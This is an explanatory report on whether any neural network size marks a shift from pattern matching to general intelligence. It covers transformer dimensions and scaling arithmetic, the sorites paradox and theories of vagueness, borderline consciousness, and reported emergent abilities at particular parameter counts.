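# Is There a Size at Which a Neural Network Stops Matching Patterns and Becomes Generally Intelligent?

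## What parameters, width, depth and context length measure

Many people think that a small neural network only matches patterns and that a large enough one may be generally intelligent, but nobody can name the single parameter, layer or token of text that makes the difference. The puzzle has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. To judge it, one first has to know what parameters, layers and tokens are.

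A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Their values start random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, and moves on to the next example.

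A language model's training examples are stretches of text, and its task is to predict what comes next. Training loss measures how badly the model does this. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, averaged over many predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right continuation, and a loss of 1 to about 37 percent.

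### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw information from other tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and text is often split into tokens irregularly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives examples from the programs that do the splitting. GPT-4's divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's treats 940 as one token and 941 as two.

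The transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the network's width, and the number of layers the list passes through in turn is the network's depth. Each layer has two parts. Attention updates a token's list with information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The feedforward part then updates each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

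Context length is how many tokens the model can take into account at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a depth of 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

The context also allows two kinds of improvement that don't change the parameters. One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt. Given a few English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, it continues with the French. The other is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" can elicit it from a large model. Each token the model writes requires another pass through all the layers, so a network of fixed size can do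 more computation on a harder question.

### How large one step is

The size of a standard transformer follows closely from its depth and width. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this approximation:

parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

The 12 comes from counting the multipliers in one layer. Attention uses four grids, each with width × width entries. The feedforward part uses two, one that expands a token's list to four times its length and one that shrinks it back. Each of these has 4 × width² entries, which brings the layer's total to 12 × width².

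For GPT-3, the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. The published figure is 175 billion. Most of the difference comes from rounding and from the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, which Kaplan and colleagues leave out of the count. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that table would add about 0.6 billion parameters.

The same arithmetic gives the size of one step on each scale. The last column uses a trend that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their own models, in which doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 as long as training data and computing power are not in short supply.

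| Step from GPT-3 | Parameters added | Growth in size | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 1 | under a billionth of a percent | under a ten-billionth of a percent |
| One unit of width | about 28 million | 0.016% | 0.001% |
| One layer | about 1.8 billion | 1% | 0.08% |
| One token of context | none in the formula | none | not covered by the trend |
| Doubling the parameters | about 174 billion | 100% | 5% |

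These predictions extend the trend far beyond its data, since the largest model used to fit it had 1.5 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats such curves as local empirical fits whose slope can differ from one regime to another. But even if the true slope were several times steeper, one extra layer would change the loss by less than one percent. A particular skill could still change suddenly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill that matters in only a few places could appear or disappear with hardly any effect on it.

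In practice, networks rarely grow by one parameter at a time. The width is the same throughout the network, so widening GPT-3 by one unit adds 28 million parameters. The nearest practical equivalent to removing one parameter is setting it to zero in a trained network. Researchers who compare sizes use much larger differences. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters and the two largest with 13 billion and 175 billion. Anything that changed between the two largest versions could have changed at any size in that gap.

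Lengthening the context adds few or no parameters, unlike increasing width or depth. In the design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, each extra token of context needs another list of numbers to mark its position, which is 12,288 parameters at GPT-3's width. By their formula, it also adds about 2.4 million arithmetic operations to the processing of each token, on top of roughly 350 billion. Some newer models need no new parameters for a longer context. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large South Korean model, describes training with a context of 128,000 tokens and then doubling it to 256,000 in use by changing a single setting.

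Depth and width can largely substitute for each other in their effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This is a large part of why people describe a network's size by its parameter count alone.

### The sizes of current models

The parameter count has become harder to interpret since 2020 because many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer in such a model contains many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and a small routing step selects a few of them for each token. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the number it uses on a given token.

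For example, the July announcement of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of 1 million tokens, with 16 of 896 experts active at a time. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 104 billion active parameters per token. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro, of which 49 billion are active.

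| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Context length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 2,048 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 128,000, or 256,000 with a changed setting |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1 million |

Kimi K3 is 16 times the size of GPT-3 by the first count, but it and the other two models are smaller than GPT-3 by the second. Because the two counts rank these models differently, anyone who says that intelligence arrives at a certain size has to say which count they mean.

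The simple formula also fails for models of this kind. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Kimi K3 efficiently, gives the model's width as 7,168. With 93 layers, the formula yields only about 57 billion parameters. The rest are in the experts, each of which holds about 33 million parameters, based on the dimensions in the same paper. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that makes roughly 2.7 trillion. Adding one expert to each of those layers would add another 3 billion parameters but leave the number used per token almost unchanged.

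Depth has stopped growing, at least in models whose designs are public. It rose from 24 layers in BERT-Large to 48 in GPT-2-XL and 96 in GPT-3 (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*), but Kimi K3 has 93 and A.X K2 has 61. Stored parameters have kept growing, and context length has grown much faster, nearly 500-fold since GPT-3.

Moonshot AI has released the parameters of Kimi K3 for download, so anyone can count them. Mistral did the same in October with Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Leading laboratories often don't disclose the number. OpenAI began withholding it with GPT-4, according to IEEE Spectrum. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about their models, a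 category that includes size.

Outsiders can only estimate the parameter counts that companies don't publish. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, describes a method developed by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI. Li tests how many facts a model can recall and compares the result with those of 89 models of known size. The method gives an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models that people most often call generally intelligent. The plausible range is 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, so the highest plausible count is about nine times the lowest.

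### Pattern recognition and general intelligence

In this report, pattern recognition means producing outputs by matching inputs to regularities learned in training. General intelligence means the ability to solve a broad range of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

The second idea has a well-known formal version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal view that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, for them, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and they include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They write the intelligence of an agent π as

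Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight and simple environments count for most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess and nothing else, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

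This measure is a real number, and no particular value marks the point where intelligence begins, whereas some rival definitions set a score to reach. Legg and Hutter illustrate the lower part of the scale with a series of very simple agents. One chooses its actions from a table of what has been rewarded after the latest observation. Another also keeps track of the step before. In an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, only the second agent can learn the rule. The extra step of memory completely changes the outcome there, but it raises the overall score only by that environment's small share, plus whatever the memory adds in other environments.

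No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can compute this measure for a real system, as its inventors acknowledge. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose something easier to estimate. They argue that "intelligence" has no stable definition and prefer to assess a model's generality, which they first define as its expected performance across a range of tasks. Generality in this sense is also a matter of degree. They add that an average can mislead, because two models can have the same mean even if one fails on easy tasks and the other on hard ones.

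People disagree about whether pattern recognition and general intelligence are opposites. Pattern recognition describes how a system arrives at its outputs, and general intelligence describes how many kinds of problem it can solve, so a system could fit both definitions. For example, a network that had learned from examples to add numbers column by column and carry the ones would be applying a pattern from its training, and it could add numbers it had never seen. Legg and Hutter note that Raven's matrices, a well-known test of human intelligence in which people choose the shape that continues a sequence, depends heavily on spotting abstract patterns, and that psychologists count it among the purest tests of general ability.

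In-context learning can be classed as pattern matching or as something more. Millière and Buckner recall that researchers once took learning from a few examples as a sign that humans do more than recognize patterns. Language models now do it well, and Millière and Buckner observe that it can also be described as completing a pattern. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

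A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block still gives a good reason to keep the contrast between pattern matching and intelligence. In 1981 he imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up answers that a large team wrote in advance. Most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, however good its conversation. Legg and Hutter disagree that internal workings matter, and score an agent only on what it achieves.

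Millière and Buckner accept that language models can reproduce stretches of their training text, much as Blockhead would, but argue that they also blend learned patterns into new outputs. They cite a tradition going back to David Hume that treats flexible copying of abstract patterns as a basis of intelligence. They also reject the argument that a model cannot think because it only predicts the next token, comparing it to the argument that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. In their view, researchers cannot tell how closely a network resembles Blockhead from its size or test scores, and have to examine what goes on inside it after training.

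## The heap argument applied to network size

Historians usually credit the paradox of the heap to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, neither do two, and if two do not, neither do three. Anyone who keeps going will conclude that a million grains do not make a heap, although they obviously do. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

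The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a heap argument. The cases must form a series along some dimension that determines whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply to one end of the series but not the other.

The version for neural networks has no canonical text. A reconstruction on the model of the heap runs as follows:

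1. A network with one parameter is not generally intelligent.
2. If a network with some number of parameters is not generally intelligent, then a network with one more parameter is not generally intelligent either.
3. Therefore, no network is generally intelligent, however many parameters it has.

For depth and context length, only the units change:

1. A network with one layer is not generally intelligent, and neither is a model that can take only one token into account.
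2. If some depth or context length is not enough for general intelligence, then one more layer or token is not enough either.
3. Therefore, no depth or context length is enough.

The second line in each case is the tolerance premise. *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (Wright, 1975) introduced the idea of tolerance. A word is tolerant if a small enough difference never affects whether it applies. The premise is very plausible for parameters, since one parameter is a tiny part of a large network.

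The heap argument works only if everything except size stays the same. A network with a trillion random parameters produces gibberish, so size alone doesn't determine what a network can do. In this argument, "a network with a billion parameters" has to mean something like the best network of that size that a given design and body of training text would yield.

### The same premise supports the opposite conclusion

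The argument also runs downward:

1. A network with 10 trillion parameters is generally intelligent.
2. If a network with some number of parameters is generally intelligent, then so is a network with one fewer.
3. Therefore, a network with one parameter is generally intelligent.

Both versions depend on the same tolerance premise. "If a billion parameters are not enough, a billion and one are not enough" is logically equivalent to "if a billion and one are enough, a billion are enough". Anyone who accepts the premise can therefore prove either that no network is intelligent or that every network is, depending on where they start, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

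A skeptic can block the downward version by denying that any network is intelligent, whereas nobody can sensibly deny that a million grains make a heap. But the heap argument also applies to brains. One nerve cell is not intelligent, and if adding one more never makes the difference, then no human being is intelligent.

The logician George Boolos noticed a more direct problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* recounts. The premise that adding one parameter never makes an unintelligent network intelligent applies at every step, so it implies that if a one-parameter network is not intelligent, neither is one with 10 trillion parameters. Few people would accept that without an argument. Someone undecided about large networks therefore has no reason to accept the premise, because it already rules out the possibility that size matters.

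Rejecting the premise also creates a problem. In ordinary logic, if it is false that one more parameter never makes the difference, then somewhere in the series a network without general intelligence is followed by one that has it, with only one more parameter. Most people find such a sharp cutoff as hard to believe in as the original conclusion. Theories of vagueness are largely attempts to resolve this dilemma.

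### Where theories of vagueness find the mistake

Most philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. The important ones are absolute borderline cases, which no further inquiry could settle. Much of the present uncertainty about particular models is more ordinary, because more testing would reduce it. A model would be an absolute borderline case of general intelligence only if people who knew everything it could do, and how it did it, still had no way to decide. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that philosophers often use heap arguments to show that a word has borderline cases. The network version can show this about "generally intelligent" even though its conclusion does not follow.

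Epistemicists hold that the tolerance premise is false. In their view, an exact number of parameters separates generally intelligent networks from the rest, and nobody can find out what that number is.

Timothy Williamson, a prominent defender of this view, argues that we can't know where the cutoff is because knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the cutoff were exactly 80 billion parameters, and someone judged that a network of that size was intelligent. They would be right only by luck, and so wouldn't know it, because they would have made the same judgment about a network with one parameter fewer and been wrong. Williamson thinks that the habits of all of a language's speakers together fix where a word's boundary lies, in a way that is as hard to predict as the weather months ahead.

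Epistemicists can also explain why the premise seems true. If the cutoff were equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 billion parameters, the chance that adding any particular parameter would cross it would be one in 100 billion. People round that to zero, even though the chances for all 100 billion parameters add up to certainty.

The chief objection to epistemicism is that nobody seems to use the word "intelligent" precisely enough to separate networks that differ by one parameter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the complaint that epistemicists explain an unknowable boundary by an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of use. Their best reply is that nature can supply a boundary where usage doesn't. For intelligence, that boundary might be a size at which networks began to work differently, but no size would be a natural boundary if networks only got steadily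 better as they grew.

Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, consider every reasonable way of making a vague word exact. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three, which put the line for general intelligence at 10 billion, 50 billion and 200 billion parameters. A statement is true if it is true under all three, false if it is false under all three, and otherwise neither. "A network with 30 billion parameters is generally intelligent" is therefore neither true nor false.

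"There is a number of parameters at which networks become generally intelligent" is true, because each of the three ways of making "generally intelligent" precise has such a number. But they don't share one, so no sentence that names a specific number as the cutoff is true. Supervaluationists can therefore reject the tolerance premise without agreeing that anyone has overlooked a special parameter.

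Critics find this hard to understand, because if it is true that a cutoff exists, some number should be the cutoff. A supervaluationist who says there is a cutoff but not really a sharp line seems to take back the first claim. Williamson also argues that once the language includes the word "definitely", supervaluationists have to give up some standard forms of reasoning, including proof by contradiction. Fine himself has changed his mind, and in a 2020 book he locates the indeterminacy in the whole series of cases. Someone going through the series has to suspend judgment somewhere, but no particular case requires it.

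**Degree theories.** Degree theorists let statements be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the truth of "this network is generally intelligent" rises evenly from 0 at 100 billion parameters to 1 at 200 billion. Each parameter then raises it by one hundred-billionth. In a standard logic of this kind, developed by Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement of the form "if A, then B" loses as much truth as is lost between A and B:

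truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B), whenever A is truer than B

Each step of the heap argument in that range is therefore 0.99999999999 true, which is why it looks flawless. Over a hundred billion steps, the tiny shortfalls in truth add up to 1, so the conclusion is completely false.

The view that truth comes in degrees is probably the closest match to what people mean when they call intelligence "a matter of degree". But nothing about a network or about language seems to make the statement "this network is generally intelligent" true to degree 0.62 instead of 0.63. There is also still a first network for which the statement is completely true, so the view keeps an exact line and only changes where it falls. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Defenders can answer that a polygon with enough sides is a useful model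 of a circle, although no circle has sides. In the same way, on their reading, the numbers describe the gradual change well but do not explain what vagueness is.

Contextualists think that the boundary moves when people look for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the horizon, which nobody can reach because it shifts with the observer. Someone who compares two networks that differ by one parameter will put both on the same side of the boundary, because comparing them makes their similarity important. Each step of the argument therefore seems right when someone considers it, but the steps are never all correct at the same time.

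Diana Raffman, one of the philosophers who developed this view, tested part of it with two psychologists. People judged a series of colors running from blue to green, then turned back after they had switched to "green." As Raffman had predicted, they kept saying "green" for some patches they had called blue on the way out. If judgments about intelligence work the same way, someone who tries models from smallest to largest will draw the line in a different place from someone who starts with the largest.

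Jason Stanley objected that the argument can hold the context fixed. In "if this network is intelligent, then that one is too, and if that one is, then the next one is", the word "intelligent" appears only once, so it seems that its meaning can't shift. Raffman replied that meaning can shift even then, as in "that elephant is big, and so is that flea". A more general worry is that the puzzle is about the networks, whether or not anyone is judging them. Contextualists may have explained why people find the argument convincing without showing which step is false.

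Adding a borderline category between networks that are clearly not intelligent and those that clearly are doesn't avoid the heap argument. One parameter would then have to turn a clear failure into a borderline case, which is no more plausible than the original cutoff. The same argument applies to "borderline" itself, and extra categories, such as "borderline borderline", only add more lines. This problem, called **higher-order vagueness**, affects any theory with a separate zone for borderline cases. That includes supervaluationism, since it is also unclear which ways of making a word exact are reasonable. Epistemicists can accept the extra lines because they already accept that all vague words have unknowable boundaries.

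Most philosophers treat higher-order vagueness, or vagueness about which cases are borderline, as a fact that a good theory has to explain. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that it doesn't exist and that belief in it comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. If he is wrong, calling a model "borderline intelligent" still leaves the question of where the borderline zone begins.

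A few philosophers accept the heap argument's conclusion. Peter Unger argued in 1979 that there are no heaps, and that vague words like "heap" apply to nothing. A follower of Unger could say that no network is generally intelligent, but would have to say the same of people. Everyone else thinks something is wrong with the tolerance premise, so the argument gives them no reason to think that large networks lack intelligence.

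### No sharp cutoff, no steep transition, no difference in kind

People who notice that no single parameter makes the difference may draw any of three conclusions. The first is that there is no sharp cutoff, meaning no exact size at which general intelligence begins. The second is that there is no steep transition, meaning no narrow range of sizes over which ability rises a great deal. The third is that there is no difference in kind, meaning that large networks work the same way as small ones and simply do more of it.

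These are independent of each other, as familiar examples show:

| Change | Sharp cutoff | Steep transition | Difference in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man going bald over thirty years | No | No | No |
| A body mass index passing 30, a common line for obesity | Yes | No | No |
| A road going up a cliff | No | Yes | No |
| A wooden beam snapping under a growing load | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fish evolving into land animals | No | No | Yes |

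The example of the breaking beam comes from *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), which pairs it with water turning to ice. Both changes are sudden, and many properties change together. A person can stub a toe on ice or rest a coin on it, for example, but not on liquid water. Yet anyone who looked closely enough, moment by moment, would find intermediate states in both changes. The obesity line is the reverse case, because it is exact but people just above it hardly differ from people just below it.

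A made-up example shows how a network's performance could rise steeply with size without a sharp cutoff. Suppose scores on some test rose from 10 percent at 9 billion parameters to 90 percent at 11 billion. Each added parameter would raise the score by an average of 0.00000004 percentage points, so the tolerance premise would look as plausible in that range as anywhere else. But the larger network, with only 22 percent more parameters, would pass most of what the smaller one failed.

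A difference in kind could also arise gradually. Suppose a small network answers addition problems by recalling sums from its training, while a large one works them out column by column. Networks of intermediate size might recall some answers and calculate others, with the share they calculate growing slowly as size increases. There would be no exact size at which networks switched from recall to calculation, but the small and large networks would still work in different ways.

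The continuum fallacy is the mistake of inferring that two things do not really differ because no sharp line separates them. Defenders of large networks can make the opposite mistake. A tiny network and a very large one may differ in kind, as they claim, but this does not imply that the difference appears at a particular size. Researchers have to measure networks at many sizes to learn how steeply they change with size, and examine how they work to learn whether they differ in kind.

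### A threshold with no number

Some people defend a threshold without saying exactly where it lies. In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *Scale, abstraction, and connectionist models*, Peck argues that networks form higher levels of abstraction once the number and complexity of their connections pass a certain point. Peck calls such points "parafinite thresholds", borrowing the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's term for quantities too large for a finite description to capture but not necessarily infinite.

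The argument starts from the idea that the same event can be described in more or less detail. A person could describe a coin toss atom by atom, or could say that heads and tails are equally likely. The simpler description covers a vast number of different atomic events, and listing them all would be useless for most purposes. Peck thinks that, similarly, a learning system whose input contains too much detail to model piece by piece either fails or develops more abstract categories that leave the detail out.

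Peck's main illustration is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Researchers at OpenAI found that some of its units respond to a dog's head facing one way and others to a head facing another way. Units in later layers combine these signals and respond to the head whichever way it faces. This is good evidence that a trained network can form an abstraction, but it comes from only one network. To show that abstractions appear only past a threshold size, someone would have to compare networks of different sizes and find that the smaller ones lack abstractions.

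Peck gives no figure for the threshold when developing the idea, and the thesis does not need an exact one. Peck argues that what looks like a single, separate level from a distance can turn out on closer inspection to be a tangle of levels with no definite borders. Such a threshold would be a real change in how networks operate, even though no particular parameter count would mark where it begins.

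### Why the premise is weaker for layers

The heap argument depends on small steps, and adding a layer is a much larger step than adding a parameter. Current models have billions or trillions of parameters but only about a hundred layers or fewer. Adding a second layer doubles a network's depth, and even at GPT-3's size, one more layer adds about 1 percent. In the degree theorists' terms, if the change from not intelligent to intelligent were spread evenly over 100 layers, each step of the argument would be only 0.99 true. If it were spread over ten layers, each step would be 0.9 true, and people might well notice the error.

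Each layer also gives the network another round of computation, which matters for some tasks. Peck explains that a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but a network with a second layer can. This does not put the cutoff for general intelligence at two layers, because general intelligence is not a precise property like the ability to compute exclusive or. But it does show that we can't assume a single layer never makes an important difference.

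A defender of the heap argument could divide the step into smaller ones. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its results to the lists of numbers that pass through it. An engineer could therefore insert a layer that adds only zeros, which would leave the network's output unchanged, and then move its parameters to useful values one at a time, even in steps of a thousandth. The tolerance premise would then be as plausible as before, and the same theories of vagueness would apply.

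People can check more of the steps when the steps are larger. A laboratory could train and test a network at every depth from 1 to 100, so the premise about depth is partly a factual claim that experiments could refute. No laboratory could test every parameter count up to 100 billion, or ever more than a tiny sample of them.

Context length falls in between. One more token lengthens a context of 2,048 tokens by 0.05 percent and a context of 1 million tokens by a ten-thousandth of a percent. The steps are much larger at the short end, where going from one token to two first allows a model to use word order. A single token can also decide whether a model solves a particular problem, if a necessary fact lies just outside its context. But that token would change the model's performance on few other problems.

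### Several dimensions make the border a surface

In each argument so far, only one quantity has varied. Real networks differ in parameter count, depth, context length and training all at once. A border is a point when one quantity varies, a line when two vary, and a surface when three vary. It consists of all the combinations that are only just enough.

The number of parameters intelligence requires therefore depends on a network's other properties, just as the length a rectangle needs to cover ten square meters depends on its width. A wider network can largely make up for having fewer layers, so a cutoff based on depth alone could separate two networks with nearly the same ability. A model that could see only one token at a time might never become intelligent, however many parameters it had.

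This is a reason, separate from vagueness, why nobody can name the parameter that makes the difference, and it would hold even if the surface were perfectly sharp. If "intelligent" is vague as well, the surface becomes a band of combinations with no clear edges.

Theories that place every case on a single scale also have trouble with concepts that have several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, where there may be no answer to which is redder. Likewise, one model may be better at unfamiliar mathematics and another at learning a new game, without either being more intelligent overall. Legg and Hutter's measure combines performance in all environments into one number, but that number depends on weights chosen in advance for each environment.

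### Why people might miss a boundary that exists

Baumgaertner shows in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* that a boundary can exist even if no one has found it. He describes a simple system, Recycle, that sorts people by age. It stores a few examples of middle age, say 40, 47 and 50, and counts anyone within five years of that range as middle-aged, so its category runs from 35 to 55. It adds each new case it accepts to its examples, so after it classifies a 53-year-old as middle-aged, the category extends to 58.

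The system has an exact boundary at every moment, but it can learn about its own category only by testing cases, and each test near the boundary can move it. Baumgaertner proves what he calls the Bounded Precision Theorem, which states that if the boundary moves by at least the distance between neighboring cases, the system can never find two neighbors that it classifies differently. If it first tests the last case inside the boundary, it accepts that case, and the boundary moves outward far enough to include the next one. If it first tests the nearest case outside, it rejects that case, and the boundary moves inward past the neighboring case.

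The system can find the boundary when the steps are larger. People can't say which of a thousand slightly different shades is the last red one, but they have little trouble with eight crayons that run from red to green. If people judge networks in a similar way, and each judgment moves their idea of intelligence by the equivalent of a billion parameters, they could never locate their boundary to the nearest parameter, but they might still easily say which of the eight versions of GPT-3 was the first to count as intelligent.

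Some evidence suggests that people do work like this. Besides Raffman's work on colors, Baumgaertner cites a 2008 study in which people's judgments about whether someone in a story really knew something varied with the stories they had considered before. He also argues that shifting categories are useful, and gives the example of soccer-playing robots that tracked colors in changing light by continually updating what counted as each color.

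He concedes that the model has a weakness. If someone gave the simple version of Recycle each age in order, it could end up classifying everyone as middle-aged, which people do not do. He suggests that people forget earlier examples, and that neighboring categories such as "old" limit how far "middle-aged" can spread.

The theorem is about the people who judge, not the things they judge, so it is not evidence that networks have a sharp cutoff. It only removes one argument against a cutoff, that nobody can find it. The theorem does not apply to categories whose boundaries never move. People can locate the end of an hour as precisely as their clocks allow, and if they defined general intelligence as a fixed score on a fixed test, they could in principle find the smallest network that reached it. That score might not capture what they meant by intelligence.

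### Consciousness may have no borderline cases, but intelligence does

Some philosophers think that consciousness, a property often associated with intelligence, cannot be vague. Simon argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be a creature, has no borderline cases. He compares it to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. Experience can be faint or confused, but in his view a creature at a given moment either has some or has none.

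Simon's argument has two main premises. The first is that for every borderline case of a word, some description would show a competent speaker why the case is borderline. A height of five feet ten inches, for example, can show why someone is borderline tall. The second is that zombies, beings physically just like people but without experience, are conceivable. If they are, no physical description can show that a creature is borderline conscious, because someone could accept the whole description and still coherently suppose that the creature had no experience. A description of experience can't show it either, because even a hazy experience, such as that of falling asleep, is still an experience. Since no description can show that a creature is borderline conscious, Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

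Schwitzgebel takes the opposite view. He argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or some systems are borderline. He sets aside the first two as too implausible for most people and then argues against a sharp line. If consciousness switched on suddenly, many other abilities should change at the same time, but studies of sleep, anesthesia and animals do not show that this always happens. If consciousness changed abruptly while everything else hardly changed, it would make little difference to what anyone thinks or does. A sharp line might instead mark where a tiny amount of experience first appears, but then it is hard to say which animal would have only that much. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably has more.

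Schwitzgebel replies to Simon that an inability to describe borderline consciousness does not show that it doesn't exist. There is nothing definite that it is like to be in a borderline state, so the demand to know what it would be like makes no sense. Our concept of consciousness may also be incomplete. In 1500, people might have wrongly thought that being alive was a sharply defined property. This reply is convincing for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on gradual physical or functional processes, as Schwitzgebel assumes. Someone more certain that consciousness is all or nothing could reject that assumption instead.

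We can decide whether intelligence has borderline cases without settling this dispute, because Simon's argument depends on the gap between physical facts and experience. General intelligence, defined as the ability to solve a broad range of problems, has no such gap. A zombie that could solve every problem a person can would be just as intelligent by that definition. Some people, like Ned Block, think that how a system reaches its answers matters too, but a physical or functional description can also include that.

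Borderline cases of intelligence are also easy to describe. A system might solve unfamiliar problems in most fields but fail in several others, or solve them only after many attempts. A competent speaker could see from that description why it is unclear whether the system counts as intelligent. Intelligence therefore satisfies Simon's first premise, which consciousness supposedly does not. Schwitzgebel adds in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis allows borderline cases.

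The claim about consciousness would matter here only if general intelligence required consciousness. In that case, a system with no experience would definitely not qualify, however capable it was. But it would still be vague how broad a conscious system's abilities had to be for it to qualify.

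## Abilities reported to appear at a certain number of parameters

The heap argument relies on the idea that no small increase in size makes a difference, but researchers have reported abilities that seemed to appear only at particular sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*.

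### Tasks that small models failed and large models passed

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of language models, each with members of different sizes. On the tasks they called emergent, the smaller members of a family did about as well as random guessing, and from some size upward the score was well above that. They mostly measured scale by the amount of computation in training, but they also listed the parameter counts at which abilities emerged:

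| Task | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Math word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering mathematics, history, law and many other subjects. In Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test even with 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters, without the design changes they had proposed.

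The sizes in the table differ by a factor of more than 10,000 and don't consistently increase with the difficulty of the task. Eight-digit addition appears at a size about 300 times smaller than three-digit addition, because researchers had trained the smaller models to write out intermediate steps.

The reported sizes are also inexact. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes scores on three-digit addition of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. By these figures, the model at the supposed threshold of 13 billion still got most of its sums wrong. Since OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between the last two sizes, the score could have risen evenly between them, by less than half a percentage point per billion parameters.

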